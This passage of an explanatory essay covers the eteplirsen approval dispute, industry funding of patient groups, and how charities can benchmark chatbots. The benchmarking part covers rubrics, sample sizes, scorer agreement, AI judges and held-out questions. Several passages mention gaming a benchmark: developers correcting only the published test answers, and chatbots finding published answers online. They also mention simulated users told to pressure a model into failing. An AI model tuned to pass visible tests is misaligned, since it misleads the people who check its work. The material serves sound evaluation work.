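| Western blot after 180 weeks | Amount of dystrophin | 0.93% of normal |
| Western blot in a second trial, after 48 weeks | Rise in the amount of dystrophin | 0.22% to 0.32% of normal |

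The fibre counts look far better because a fibre with a trace of dystrophin counts the same as a healthy one. If 17.4% of the fibres contained all the dystrophin in the 0.93% figure, each had on average about 5% of the normal amount. The 0.93% figure was also uncertain, because only three of the 11 boys tested at that point had usable samples from before treatment. Sarepta therefore added tissue from six other patients, and all the untreated samples came from a different muscle from the treated ones.

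The second trial, study 301, avoided these problems by comparing samples of the same muscle in the same boys, and gave usable results for 12 of them. The rise in dystrophin was statistically significant but equal to about 0.3 percent of the normal level, which Unger compared to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from a path under ten inches of snow.

### The families and the advisory committee

The families had based their hopes on the 2013 article. Sarepta promoted it in a press release that Unger thought raised "wildly unrealistic expectations", and the company then said those expectations had made another placebo trial impossible. By 2016 both sides at the FDA agreed the article was misleading, though nobody had retracted it. The patients had relied on the manufacturer for the evidence they used in their campaign. A charity that relies on an AI developer's own test results would be in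 a similar position, even if it had never taken the developer's money.

Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, brought her reviewers to between six and 12 meetings with Duchenne groups, which boys and their parents often attended. One reviewer told Borio's board that the meetings were "intense," "personal," and "intimidating."

More than 900 patients, relatives and carers came to the advisory committee's meeting on 25 April 2016, according to Duchenne UK's *FDA AdComm for Eteplirsen*, and more than 50 people had registered to speak. Woodcock had asked for an unusually long public hearing. The reviewers feared that it would leave too little time for their own presentation and asked for a second day, but their superiors refused.

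The committee voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the boys' results were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. It then voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, as Brennan reported in *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* (2016). Both patient representatives and the consumer representative voted for accelerated approval, and without them the vote would have been 7–3 against. According to Duchenne UK, the three members who abstained on the first question said parents' testimony had moved them.

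A committee can learn things from testimony like this that a walking test misses, such as whether a boy can still feed himself. But parents cannot see how their son would have done without the drug. Unger gave an example from the 1990s, when surgeons used lasers to cut channels in the heart muscle of people with severe angina. Patients reported less pain and could exercise longer on treadmills, and in some cases the improvement lasted over a year. Later trials that compared the operation with a sham procedure found that it did not work. By then thousands of people had had it. A review of the evidence found that 6.8% of patients who had the operation died within 30 days, compared with 0.8% of those who did not.

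The families also had support from specialists. More than 35 professors and other experts complained of mistakes in the FDA's briefing papers, as Brennan reported in *Academic DMD Experts Criticize ‘Errors’ in FDA Ad Com Briefing Documents* (2016). Duchenne doctors at UCLA (2016) wrote to Woodcock in July that the evidence was sufficient for accelerated approval. The families, like AIDS activists before them, were taking sides in an argument that experts were already having.

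### The dispute inside the FDA

The FDA does not have to follow its committees' advice, and Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. She told the meeting that regulators take great care not to approve a useless drug but give little thought to the opposite mistake of rejecting one that works, which harms patients. She also argued that earlier studies were too unreliable to set a minimum useful level of dystrophin, and that amounts between zero and 10% of normal probably mattered a good deal.

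Unger thought patients would need about 10% of the normal level of dystrophin before the disease changed course. Dystrophin is a structural protein, so a trace of it can't act repeatedly as a trace of an enzyme can. Unger and Woodcock also drew different conclusions from the same boys. Woodcock found that those with more dystrophin declined more slowly on a scale of everyday movements. Unger looked at the six-minute walk. Of the five boys who had held up best on it, two had the highest dystrophin levels and three had almost none. With about ten boys in total, either pattern could have been chance.

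Sarepta told the FDA that it faced "dire financial constraints" and demanded a written assurance of approval if new data showed a rise in dystrophin, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. On 3 June Woodcock wrote that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days of receiving data that showed a meaningful increase. The data, from study 301, arrived on 27 June and disappointed her, but she still decided to approve the drug. She told Borio's board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and its related drugs without approval.

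Unger appealed. The board found that he had had a fair chance to make his case, but it was troubled by Woodcock's early and heavy involvement. Borio personally considered the evidence inadequate and the dose probably too low. The boys in study 301 were taking 30 milligrams per kilogram a week, and the reviewers wanted Sarepta to test at least 200. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved eteplirsen on 19 September. Sarepta put the average cost at $300,000 per patient, and its shares rose by more than 80%, according to *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval for First DMD Drug* (Brennan, 2016).

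It is hard to say how far the families brought this about. Unger alone received 2,792 emails urging approval, and some messages to the agency were abusive. Unger and the anonymous reviewer both thought Woodcock was preoccupied with pressure from patient groups and Congress. Woodcock said she became involved because of public interest in the 2013 article, encouragement from the previous commissioner and a long-held belief that her reviewers were too strict. The April 2016 testimony cannot have produced her preference, which she already held in 2014, but the families' earlier campaigning may well have strengthened it.

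### What later trials found

European regulators refused to approve the same drug in May 2018 and confirmed the refusal that September, as EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Exondys (eteplirsen)* (2018) records. They objected to the comparison with past patients and wanted proof that such small amounts of dystrophin brought lasting benefits, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *CHMP Opposes Approval of Exondys 51 to Treat DMD in Europe*.

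Sarepta still had to run a trial to confirm that eteplirsen works. BioPharma Dive (2025) reports that the FDA required only a comparison of doses, although Brennan's report of the approval says the trial would compare the drug with a placebo. The trial Sarepta registered, *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*, matches BioPharma Dive's account. It has 160 participants, started in July 2020 and had a completion date of October 2026, ten years after the approval. If boys on higher doses do better, that will be good evidence that the drug works, but if all the groups do equally well, the families still won't know whether it helps.

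The closest thing to an answer so far comes from two related drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, which work the same way on other sections of the gene. The FDA gave them accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021. Sarepta tested them against placebo in 225 boys aged 6 to 13, according to a company letter that Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), an American patient group, passed on to families. After 96 weeks, treated boys did not climb four steps significantly faster than boys on placebo. Less than a year before announcing the result, Sarepta had changed the main measure from the six-minute walk to the stair climb, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* (2025).

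Sarepta blamed the Covid-19 pandemic, when boys missed doses and stayed indoors, and said that the trends favoured the drugs. The company may be right, and the trial's failure doesn't prove that eteplirsen is useless, but the trial was a far better test than the 12-boy study.

Sarepta's chief executive also told analysts that the FDA had agreed to seek withdrawal only if "no relevant analysis" confirmed a benefit, BioPharma Dive reports. That would be a very easy condition to meet. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo in any one analysis. The chance that at least one of *k* independent analyses favours it is

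1 − 0.975^k

which is about 40% for 20 analyses. Real analyses of the same boys overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company that goes on looking has a fair chance of finding something.

In June 2026 the FDA agreed to consider full approval for both drugs, with a decision due by 28 February 2027, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS 45* (2026). Sarepta's announcement quoted the patient group's head thanking the FDA for its engagement with the Duchenne community. Sarepta's four Duchenne products, all first approved on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, brought in close to $2 billion in 2024.

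### Flibanserin, aducanumab and Relyvrio

The campaign for flibanserin, a pill for low sexual desire in women, is a clearer case of a company paying for advocacy. The FDA rejected the pill in 2010 and 2013. Even the Score, a campaign partly funded by the manufacturer, then accused the agency of sexism for approving drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. The FDA approved flibanserin in 2015, though some women's health groups opposed approval. A charge of sexism may be a good reason to look at an application again, but it has no bearing on whether the pill works.

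In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The evidence that it slowed the disease had not convinced the agency's advisers. The Alzheimer's Association had campaigned for approval, and a former member of ACT UP, writing in The Nation, called its support "boosterism". The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

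Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, had a shorter and more creditable history. The FDA approved it in 2022 on the results of one fairly small trial, after patients had pressed hard for it. A larger trial was already running, and the manufacturer had said publicly that it would withdraw the drug if that trial failed. The trial failed in 2024, and the company withdrew Relyvrio within weeks. Patients had spent time and money on a drug that didn't help them, but they found out in under two years.

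### How much industry money patient groups receive

McCoy, Carniol and colleagues (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations*, examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 large American patient groups with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. They found that 83% reported money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. The true share could be higher, because 13 of the 18 groups that reported none gave no information about their donors. Only one group said it refused such money.

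Of the 59 groups that published how much they received from industry, 23 received at least $1 million a year. At least 11 got a tenth or more of their revenue from industry and 20 got less than a tenth, but the other 28 reported too vaguely for McCoy and colleagues to tell. Current or former industry executives sat on the boards of at least 39% of the 104 groups. Only 12% had published a policy on conflicts between the organisation and its donors.

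Most patient groups are much smaller than these. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* (2017) describes a survey by Susannah Rose and colleagues of a random sample of 439 American groups. Leaders of 289 groups replied, and the median revenue of those groups was nearly $300,000. About 67% of those who answered the question took industry money, and 12% of the funded groups got more than half their income from it. Only 8% of leaders said they had felt pressure to conform to donors' interests. That figure is probably too low, since leaders who had given in to pressure would have little reason to admit it, and some might not have noticed it.

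Companies elsewhere give on a similar scale. *Under-reported relationship* found that companies in the UK gave more than £57 million to 508 patient organisations between 2012 and 2016, and that the yearly total more than doubled. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites a 2020 BMJ systematic review by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 73% of industry-funded groups did not disclose the money on their websites. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups’ Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) compared what groups told Canada's drug-assessment agency with their own websites and with companies' disclosures. All three sources were incomplete and inconsistent with one another.

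Industry funding is common, but *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a review of the research, found that most patient groups did not depend on it financially, though a few in the UK relied on it heavily.

### Whether the money changes what groups say

None of these studies shows that a donation changed a group's position on a particular drug. Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy's *Patient advocacy groups raking in pharmaceutical dollars* (2017) quotes McCoy telling reporters that the patient voice was "speaking with a pharma accent", but that claim goes further than the data. Companies presumably prefer to fund groups that already agree with them, so funded groups would favour new drugs more often even if the money had no effect. The Duchenne parents, for example, would have wanted a treatment for their sons without any donation. To test whether donations change positions,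 researchers would need to compare funded and unfunded groups' positions on the same drug, and preferably follow the same groups before and after a donation.

Industry money may affect what a group leaves out more than what it says. McCoy and colleagues mention complaints that funded groups kept quiet about proposals to lower drug prices that could have helped their own members. Such silence is harder to detect than a biased statement, because most organisations say nothing about most subjects.

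Some groups reply that they keep donors out of decisions. The National Kidney Foundation told reporters that industry support did not drive its policy positions, and that the one industry member on its 24-person board could not vote on matters affecting that member's business, according to The Rheumatologist. The Arthritis Foundation said it allowed no industry members on its board. Others argue that they have no choice but to take industry money. Industry is the largest source of money for patient groups, and government grants are small or nonexistent, according to *The challenge of sarcomas*, which is written from the perspective of patient groups for these rare cancers. It recommends that groups have several donors and take no money tied to a donor's own products. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* calls instead for more public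 funding, which would address the problem more directly if governments were willing to pay.

The groups' other defence has nothing to do with money. People who are dying, or whose children are, can reasonably accept more uncertainty than a regulator would. Suppose a drug has probability *p* of working, brings benefit *B* if it does, and does harm *C* if it does not. Taking it makes sense when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

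or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than C / (B + C). A family who think the possible benefit is ten times the possible harm should take a drug with anything over about a 9% chance of working. Few people would call a 9% chance "reasonably likely", so the family can be right to want the drug and the FDA right to refuse it.

Unger answered that *C* was larger than the families supposed. Many boys were getting weekly infusions through permanent catheters, which can cause serious infections. Some might stop taking steroids that were helping them, or be unwilling to give up eteplirsen to join a trial of something better. That last harm falls on other patients, including boys too young to have been diagnosed, and nobody spoke for them at the hearing.

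### The argument from ACT UP's veterans

Groups that campaign for faster drug approval often cite ACT UP as their model. A former ACT UP member, writing in The Nation in 2023, recalls that its slogan was "Access AND answers" and thinks these groups forget that it later demanded proof as well as speed.

The writer's immediate target was a bill in Congress, the Promising Pathways Act. It would let companies sell drugs conditionally without even the surrogate-endpoint evidence required for accelerated approval, and give them up to eight years to supply data. The writer mainly objects that permission to sell a drug is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its trials. When the FDA reviewed drugs that predated the 1962 law on effectiveness, it judged a third of them ineffective.

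Patient groups are divided over the bill. The National Organization for Rare Disorders opposed it, arguing that it would expose patients to unsafe and ineffective medicines. The National Breast Cancer Coalition wants approvals to be based on results that matter to patients, not on unproven surrogate endpoints.

The writer would bring back the parallel track, in which companies supply the drug free. For eteplirsen this might have worked scientifically. Sarepta said in 2013 that a placebo trial was no longer feasible, yet it later found 225 boys for the placebo trial of the sister drugs. That trial took nine years, however. Paying for the parallel track would have been harder. Bristol-Myers could afford to give ddI to thousands of people with AIDS, but Sarepta was telling the FDA that it was running out of money. Companies often say they cannot afford such schemes, and the writer accuses them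 of holding patients hostage. Sarepta's shortage of money may have been real, in which case someone else, perhaps the government, would have had to pay for the drug.

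## How a group turns its knowledge into a test

Unlike the families who campaigned for eteplirsen, a charity that worries about a chatbot can make its own measurements. Turning a chatbot's answers into evidence takes several steps:

1. Collect the questions that people really ask.
2. Choose which harms to test for.
3. Write test questions, or design simulated users who will hold whole conversations.
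4. Agree on reference answers and a rubric.
5. Put the questions to each system repeatedly.
6. Score the answers.
7. Check whether different scorers agree.
8. Publish the results, but hold some questions back.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers by hand. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, started a third project with the psychiatrist John Torous in December 2025 (NAMI, 2025), but it does not appear to have published any scores yet.

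### Collecting questions and choosing harms

A charity with a support line can start from its call notes. It could take every question from a few ordinary weeks, remove anything that identifies the caller, and keep the original wording, because people rarely phrase questions the way they appear in a leaflet. A man who asks what low-fat meals he can cook for his wife, who has pancreatic cancer, mistakenly assumes she needs a low-fat diet. A chatbot that would correct this mistake if asked directly about low-fat diets may still give him the recipes.

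Callers are not a random sample of patients, so the charity needs other sources too. The broadcasters used search data. They combined the top questions from BBC audiences with data from the EBU, then kept the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered in material a chatbot could use. This condition suited their interest in how chatbots treat their journalism, but it also excluded subjects with little good material, where chatbots may do worse.

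The choice of questions can affect the result as much as the choice of chatbot. In the broadcasters' study, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A group that wants a single overall figure should therefore weight each question by how often people ask it:

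overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each w is a question's share of real enquiries and each p is how often the chatbot gets it wrong. Suppose three questions make up 60%, 30% and 10% of calls, and a chatbot gets them wrong 2%, 10% and 40% of the time. The weighted failure rate is 8.2%, while a plain average of the three would be 17.3%.

A group can't choose which harms to test by frequency alone, since a rare mistake about suicide may matter more than a common one about sleep. NAMI began with three areas: how AI tools respond to someone in a crisis, whether their information is accurate, and whether they treat people of different cultures and identities with respect. Torous told Clegg (2025), in *Feasible but Fragile*, that the team would meet patient groups around the country and ask what most excited and worried them about chatbots. According to NAMI's *FAQ*, patients, relatives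 and volunteers will help shape the scenarios, say what a safe and supportive answer looks like, and review the chatbots' replies.

This is a sensible way to decide what counts as a failure, but the group also has to decide how bad each failure is. Psychiatrists generally treat a four-point fall on a standard depression questionnaire as clinically significant. Torous told Eck (2026), in *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*, that there are no comparable agreed definitions for degrees of chatbot harm, except that suicide is the worst. NAMI's members will have to agree on a scale before anyone can score severity.

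The project's progress is unclear. In May 2026, Eck said that its platform, MindBench.ai, already profiled and benchmarked AI tools and let users report faults such as a wrong suicide hotline number. But on the project's own page, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and NAMI's *MindBench.ai*, the partners write that they are still building the resource, and they list what they evaluate but give no scores. A third-party wiki, GiveCare's *NAMI AI Evaluation*, credits NAMI and Torous with five criteria, including that a tool should not make false claims about privacy. If that is right, the design has changed since the launch.

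Consulting patients takes time, and developers are already publishing their own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI, whose models NAMI might want to test, published a benchmark built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). If benchmarks like this become standard before NAMI has its own, NAMI's members will have less say in what counts as harm.

### Single questions and simulated users

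A single question is easy to repeat and score. The broadcasters asked each question in a new chat and began it with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see how the chatbots used the broadcasters' material. Few people would add such a request, so the study measured a slightly unusual kind of use.

Other harms appear only after several exchanges, for instance when a chatbot gives in to someone who keeps asking for a forbidden answer. Evaluators can test for these with a simulated user, a second AI model that plays a person. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets experts who cannot program contribute such tests. An expert submits a behaviour to look for, evidence that it matters, a description of the user, and example answers that do and do not show the behaviour. An AI model turns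 the submission into specific criteria, which the project's own experts check. Another model writes three scenarios for each criterion, each with a teenage and an adult version.

A scenario gives the simulated user a character, a reason for wanting help and planned moves at particular points. In one example, a learner wants the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and at the third turn adds that enrolment is about to close. The conversation lasts up to six turns. Between the planned moves, the simulated user adapts to what the chatbot says.

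The planned moves make conversations easier to compare. The researchers ran the same scenarios several times. With planned moves, pairs of runs differed 6.1% of the time on whether they covered a given aim, compared with 18.9% without them.

Simulated users also have to sound like real ones. Ten of the project's own experts rated 81% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but a helpline nurse would be a better judge of whether a simulated cancer patient talks like a patient. The evaluation organisation Transluce used anonymised information about real conversations, supplied by two developers, to improve its simulated users.

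### Reference answers and rubrics

A reference answer sets out what a good reply must and must not contain, and the rubric turns these requirements into marks. For the low-fat question, a charity might fail any answer that recommends a low-fat diet as routine, and give separate marks for mentioning enzyme capsules and for asking whether the person has diabetes. The charity's nurses and dietitians should settle their disagreements before they see any chatbot's answers, or they may adjust the standard to fit the results.

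Full Fact scored answers on whether they were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent, and balanced on civic questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. To catch the second mistake, the reference answer has to include where each rule applies. Otherwise, a scorer could mark an answer correct because it was true in England.

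The broadcasters' rubric classed an inaccuracy as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and as a lesser issue if it could not. Journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, so later news could not make it wrong. Health charities would need the same rule for guidelines that change.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The second column below is calculated from the counts in the study's appendix, and the others are the EBU's reported percentages.

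| Chatbot | Significant factual inaccuracy | Significant sourcing issue | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 76% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 30% |

Gemini came last overall by a wide margin because it cited sources badly or not at all. Broadcasters have good reason to care whether a chatbot credits them properly, and readers need sources to check an answer. But Gemini also had the lowest share of answers with significant factual errors, so someone who mainly wants to know whether the facts are right would draw nearly the opposite conclusion about it. The figures are also old, since they describe the free products of May and June 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first study, published that February.

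Combining criteria into one score can hide dangerous answers. Which?, a British consumer group, scored five AI tools' answers to 15 questions about money under five headings, and each tool's overall score matches a plain average of its scores under those headings. ChatGPT and Perplexity both got 60% overall, but for ethical responsibility ChatGPT scored 54% and Perplexity 47%. With a plain average, clear writing can make up for bad advice. In a health test, it would be better to fail any answer that contains dangerous advice, however well it scores under the other headings.

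### How many answers a test needs

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question on different days, as the title of Full Fact's report suggests. A single try therefore says little. If a fault appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears in 5% of answers, a group that tries 22 times has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.95^22) of seeing it at least once. It would need 59 tries for a 95% chance.

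The same formula shows what a clean result is worth. If the group sees no faults in n tries, it can ask how common the fault could be and still have escaped notice 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for small p the answer is close to

p = 3/n

If a group checks n answers and finds no faults, it can say with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. That limit is roughly 14% after 22 clean answers, which is not very reassuring if the fault is dangerous, and 1% after 300.

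Both results assume that the tries are independent, and repeated runs of the same question are not. Asking 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but if the chatbot always gets a particular question wrong, the seventieth wrong answer adds almost nothing to the first. Survey statisticians allow for this with

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs of each question and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the answers to one question are. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,540 answers would be worth about 43 independent ones. If it were 1, they would be worth 22. Repeated runs show how reliably a chatbot answers a given question, while more questions show how it does across the subject. A charity that can afford only a few hundred answers should probably spend them on more questions with a handful of runs each, unless it suspects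 that the answers vary a lot from day to day.

For a fault that does appear, the 95% margin of error on the measured rate p is about

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The broadcasters had about 680 answers from each chatbot, so ChatGPT's 36% has a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. The true margin is wider because the answers came from only 30 questions. The study therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT or Copilot, at 37%, did better, but Gemini clearly did worse on the broadcasters' criteria. With 15 questions, a two-point gap like the one between Gemini and Copilot in the Which? test probably means nothing.

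### Why a red-team finding is not a failure rate

Red teamers often keep trying until a system fails, so the number of faults they find depends on how hard they look and doesn't show how often the system fails.

In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put neutral questions about claims they were about to check to several Gemini models, ChatGPT and X's chatbot, Grok. In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, including answers from several chatbots that described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. It did not say how many answers it had collected, so this trial did not produce a failure rate either. The rate would be about one in five if there were 200 answers, but about one in 50 if there were 2,000. Even with the total, the rate would apply only to questions about doubtful claims circulating online, many of them about fake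 or mislabelled images. These are harder than most questions people ask.

The same caution applies to much larger tests. In ImpactBench conversations that tested for a harmful behaviour, AI models avoided it only 53.1% of the time. This does not mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations do harm, because the simulated users had secret instructions to provoke a failure, and reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. But the choice of situations may explain more of the failures than the pressure does. In a smaller experiment, the instructions to provoke failures raised the share of conversations with a failure from 35.9% to 39.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

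The broadcasters avoided this problem by taking questions from real searches regardless of difficulty, and the EBU describes the study as "not adversarial testing". Their 45% is a real rate, but only for those 30 questions asked with that opening request.

A charity that finds even one AI answer telling a patient to stop taking insulin should report it immediately, before it knows how common such answers are. It can then reword the question in ordinary language, ask it a fixed number of times and record every answer. This makes the red-team finding part of a benchmark.

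### Whether scorers agree

The broadcasters' 271 journalists marked about 11 answers each. The organisers hid which chatbot had written each answer, and gave the journalists briefings and examples of significant and lesser issues. Project teams then checked every issue a journalist had called significant. This would have removed many false alarms but was much less likely to catch a serious error that a journalist had missed. The study's methodology appendix doesn't report how often two journalists agreed, so some differences between countries could come from stricter or more lenient marking.

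To measure agreement, two people score the same answers without consulting each other. Suppose they mark 100 answers as follows.

| | Second scorer: harmful | Second scorer: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer: harmful | 20 | 10 |
| First scorer: safe | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100, but they would have agreed on many of these by luck. Each scorer called 30% of the answers harmful. If they had done so at random, they would both have said "harmful" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both said "safe" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

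kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means the scorers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely, so these scorers are about halfway between the two. Because they disagree on some answers, the share counted as harmful doubles from 20% if the group requires both scorers to call an answer harmful to 40% if one is enough.

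Raw agreement is most misleading when faults are rare. Suppose the two scorers had both marked the same 2 answers harmful and the same 88 safe, and each had marked 5 others harmful that the other scorer marked safe. They would have agreed on 90% of the answers, but kappa would be only 0.23, because they mostly disagreed about which answers were harmful.

A low kappa usually means that the rubric is vague. The scorers can talk through the answers they disagreed on, rewrite the rubric and test it on a new batch. But sometimes experts really do disagree. Several outside experts marked the same ImpactBench conversations on four criteria, and pairs of them agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the criterion. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had helped a learner work something out rather than doing it for them. When better wording doesn't help, the group should publish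 the disagreement rather than force a single verdict.

### When an AI model can do the scoring

Scoring by hand takes so long that it limits how much a group can test. ImpactBench produced 48,540 conversations and used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to score them. For each conversation, the model marked whether a particular behaviour was present and gave a short reason, without being told whether the behaviour counted as good or bad.

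Archiwaranguprok and colleagues then asked 19 outside experts to mark a sample. The AI scorer agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667), which is better than the imaginary scorers above. But the figure seems to cover only the four criteria that several experts marked, which would be 36 conversations. With so few, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

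The AI scorer also appears to have agreed with the experts more than they agreed with one another. A majority verdict is easier to match than a single person's, so this doesn't make the scorer a better judge than the experts. If five experts each independently give the right verdict 80% of the time, any two will agree 68% of the time, but the majority will be right 94% of the time. An equally accurate sixth expert would agree with that majority about 77% of the time.

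The scorer was not entirely consistent either. The researchers gave it the same 240 conversations three times, and it reached the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them. It was more consistent on harmful behaviours (90%) than on helpful ones (75%), which is useful to a charity that mainly wants to find dangerous advice.

Even a fairly accurate scorer can badly overstate how common a rare fault is. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 are harmful, and the AI scorer catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of safe ones. It would flag 18 harmful answers and 49 safe ones. The group would report a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and almost three quarters of the flagged answers would be false alarms. People can remove the false alarms by reading the 67 flagged answers instead of all 1,000. They should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, to see what the scorer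 misses.

Two other features of ImpactBench show why people need to stay involved. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the ten models and was also one of them. It came second overall, just behind another GPT-5.6 model. Both may well have deserved their ranks, but a group that publishes rankings should repeat the scoring with a model from a different company. On seven criteria about chatbots intruding on people's planning, every model failed in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to audit the rubric and the scoring before attributing these failures to the models.

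AI scoring works best when the rubric covers something definite, such as whether the answer gave the right crisis number or recommended a low-fat diet. People should judge whether a reply would comfort a frightened patient, at least until a group has shown that an AI scorer agrees with patients. In either case, the group should first have people mark a sample that contains plenty of bad answers, and use the AI scorer only if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. The group needs to repeat that check whenever it changes the rubric or the scoring model.

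### Publishing the results and holding questions back

A group has to publish its questions, reference answers, rubric and scores, and the name of each product, its settings and the dates, so that others can repeat the test. Full Fact promised full publication in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, and the October report includes the questions, the benchmark answers and the analysis in an appendix. Anyone, including the companies, can check an answer they think was marked unfairly.

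The drawback is that a developer can now correct those 22 answers without fixing the underlying faults. The answers may also improve without the developer doing anything. In the earlier trial, some chatbots gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its articles, and cited the articles as evidence. A chatbot that searches the web may likewise find the published benchmark answers, which would raise its score on those questions even if it was no better in general at telling Scottish rules from English ones.

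A group can guard against this by writing twice as many questions as it needs, dividing them at random and publishing only half. A chatbot should at first score about the same on both halves. If it later rises from 70% to 95% on the published half but only to 72% on the hidden half, its developer has probably corrected its answers to the published questions without fixing the underlying fault. With 22 questions in each half, a gap of ten points could easily be chance, so small benchmarks can detect only large differences. Readers also have to trust the group about the hidden questions, so it could let an independent expert inspect them in confidence.

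Hidden questions do not stay secret, because the group has to send them to the company's computers to ask them. A developer could try to find them by looking for the same wording day after day. The group can replace some hidden questions in each round and publish the ones it retires, while keeping enough old ones to compare results over time.

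## Whether domain groups find faults that others miss

A benchmark catches only the faults that its designers thought to look for. The main argument for using a charity as an evaluator is that it would look for faults that developers and general testers wouldn't think of. The direct way to check this is to have people with and without the relevant knowledge examine the same thing, and count what each group finds. Drug-safety researchers have done this for side effects. Researchers who study AI systems have mostly recruited one kind of evaluator and reported what they found.

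### What patients report about side effects

The UK's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected side effects from both patients and health professionals. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes an evaluation that compared reports from 5,180 patients and 20,949 professionals between October 2005 and September 2007. The patients listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail. A similar share of each group's reports were serious. The two groups also differed in which drugs and reactions they reported.

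*The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a literature review in which about 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports. Patients also described how severe their symptoms were and how the symptoms affected their daily lives.

These are only suspected reactions. A patient who gets headaches after starting a drug can't be sure that the drug caused them, so some of the extra reports are probably false alarms. The 11% to 35% range also covers only what professionals left out, and patients may have left things out too. Even so, this is good evidence that people who take a drug notice problems that their doctors don't hear about or don't report.

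Patients know when they feel sick, but people who get bad advice from a chatbot often can't tell that it is bad, because they asked about something they didn't know. Lived experience may therefore be less useful for finding a chatbot's wrong answers than for finding a treatment's side effects.

### Chatbot advice for survivors of abuse

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions from people whose partners use phones, online accounts or trackers to watch and control them. The researchers, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, chose 193 questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research on survivors. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Two of the researchers are trained in advocacy for survivors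 and work with them directly.

Of the 193 questions, 54 could have come from abusers looking for help. For the rest, the researchers marked 268 answers against guidance from survivors' organisations and other authoritative sources, and found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The individual faults are more informative than the total:

- The chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it does not solve, such as spyware or harassment.
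- They failed 49 times to say that spyware can survive a factory reset if someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions.
- They failed 80 times to warn that changing a device or account could provoke the abuser.
- None of them mentioned that an abuser who knows unusually much about a survivor's phone activity may have installed spyware.

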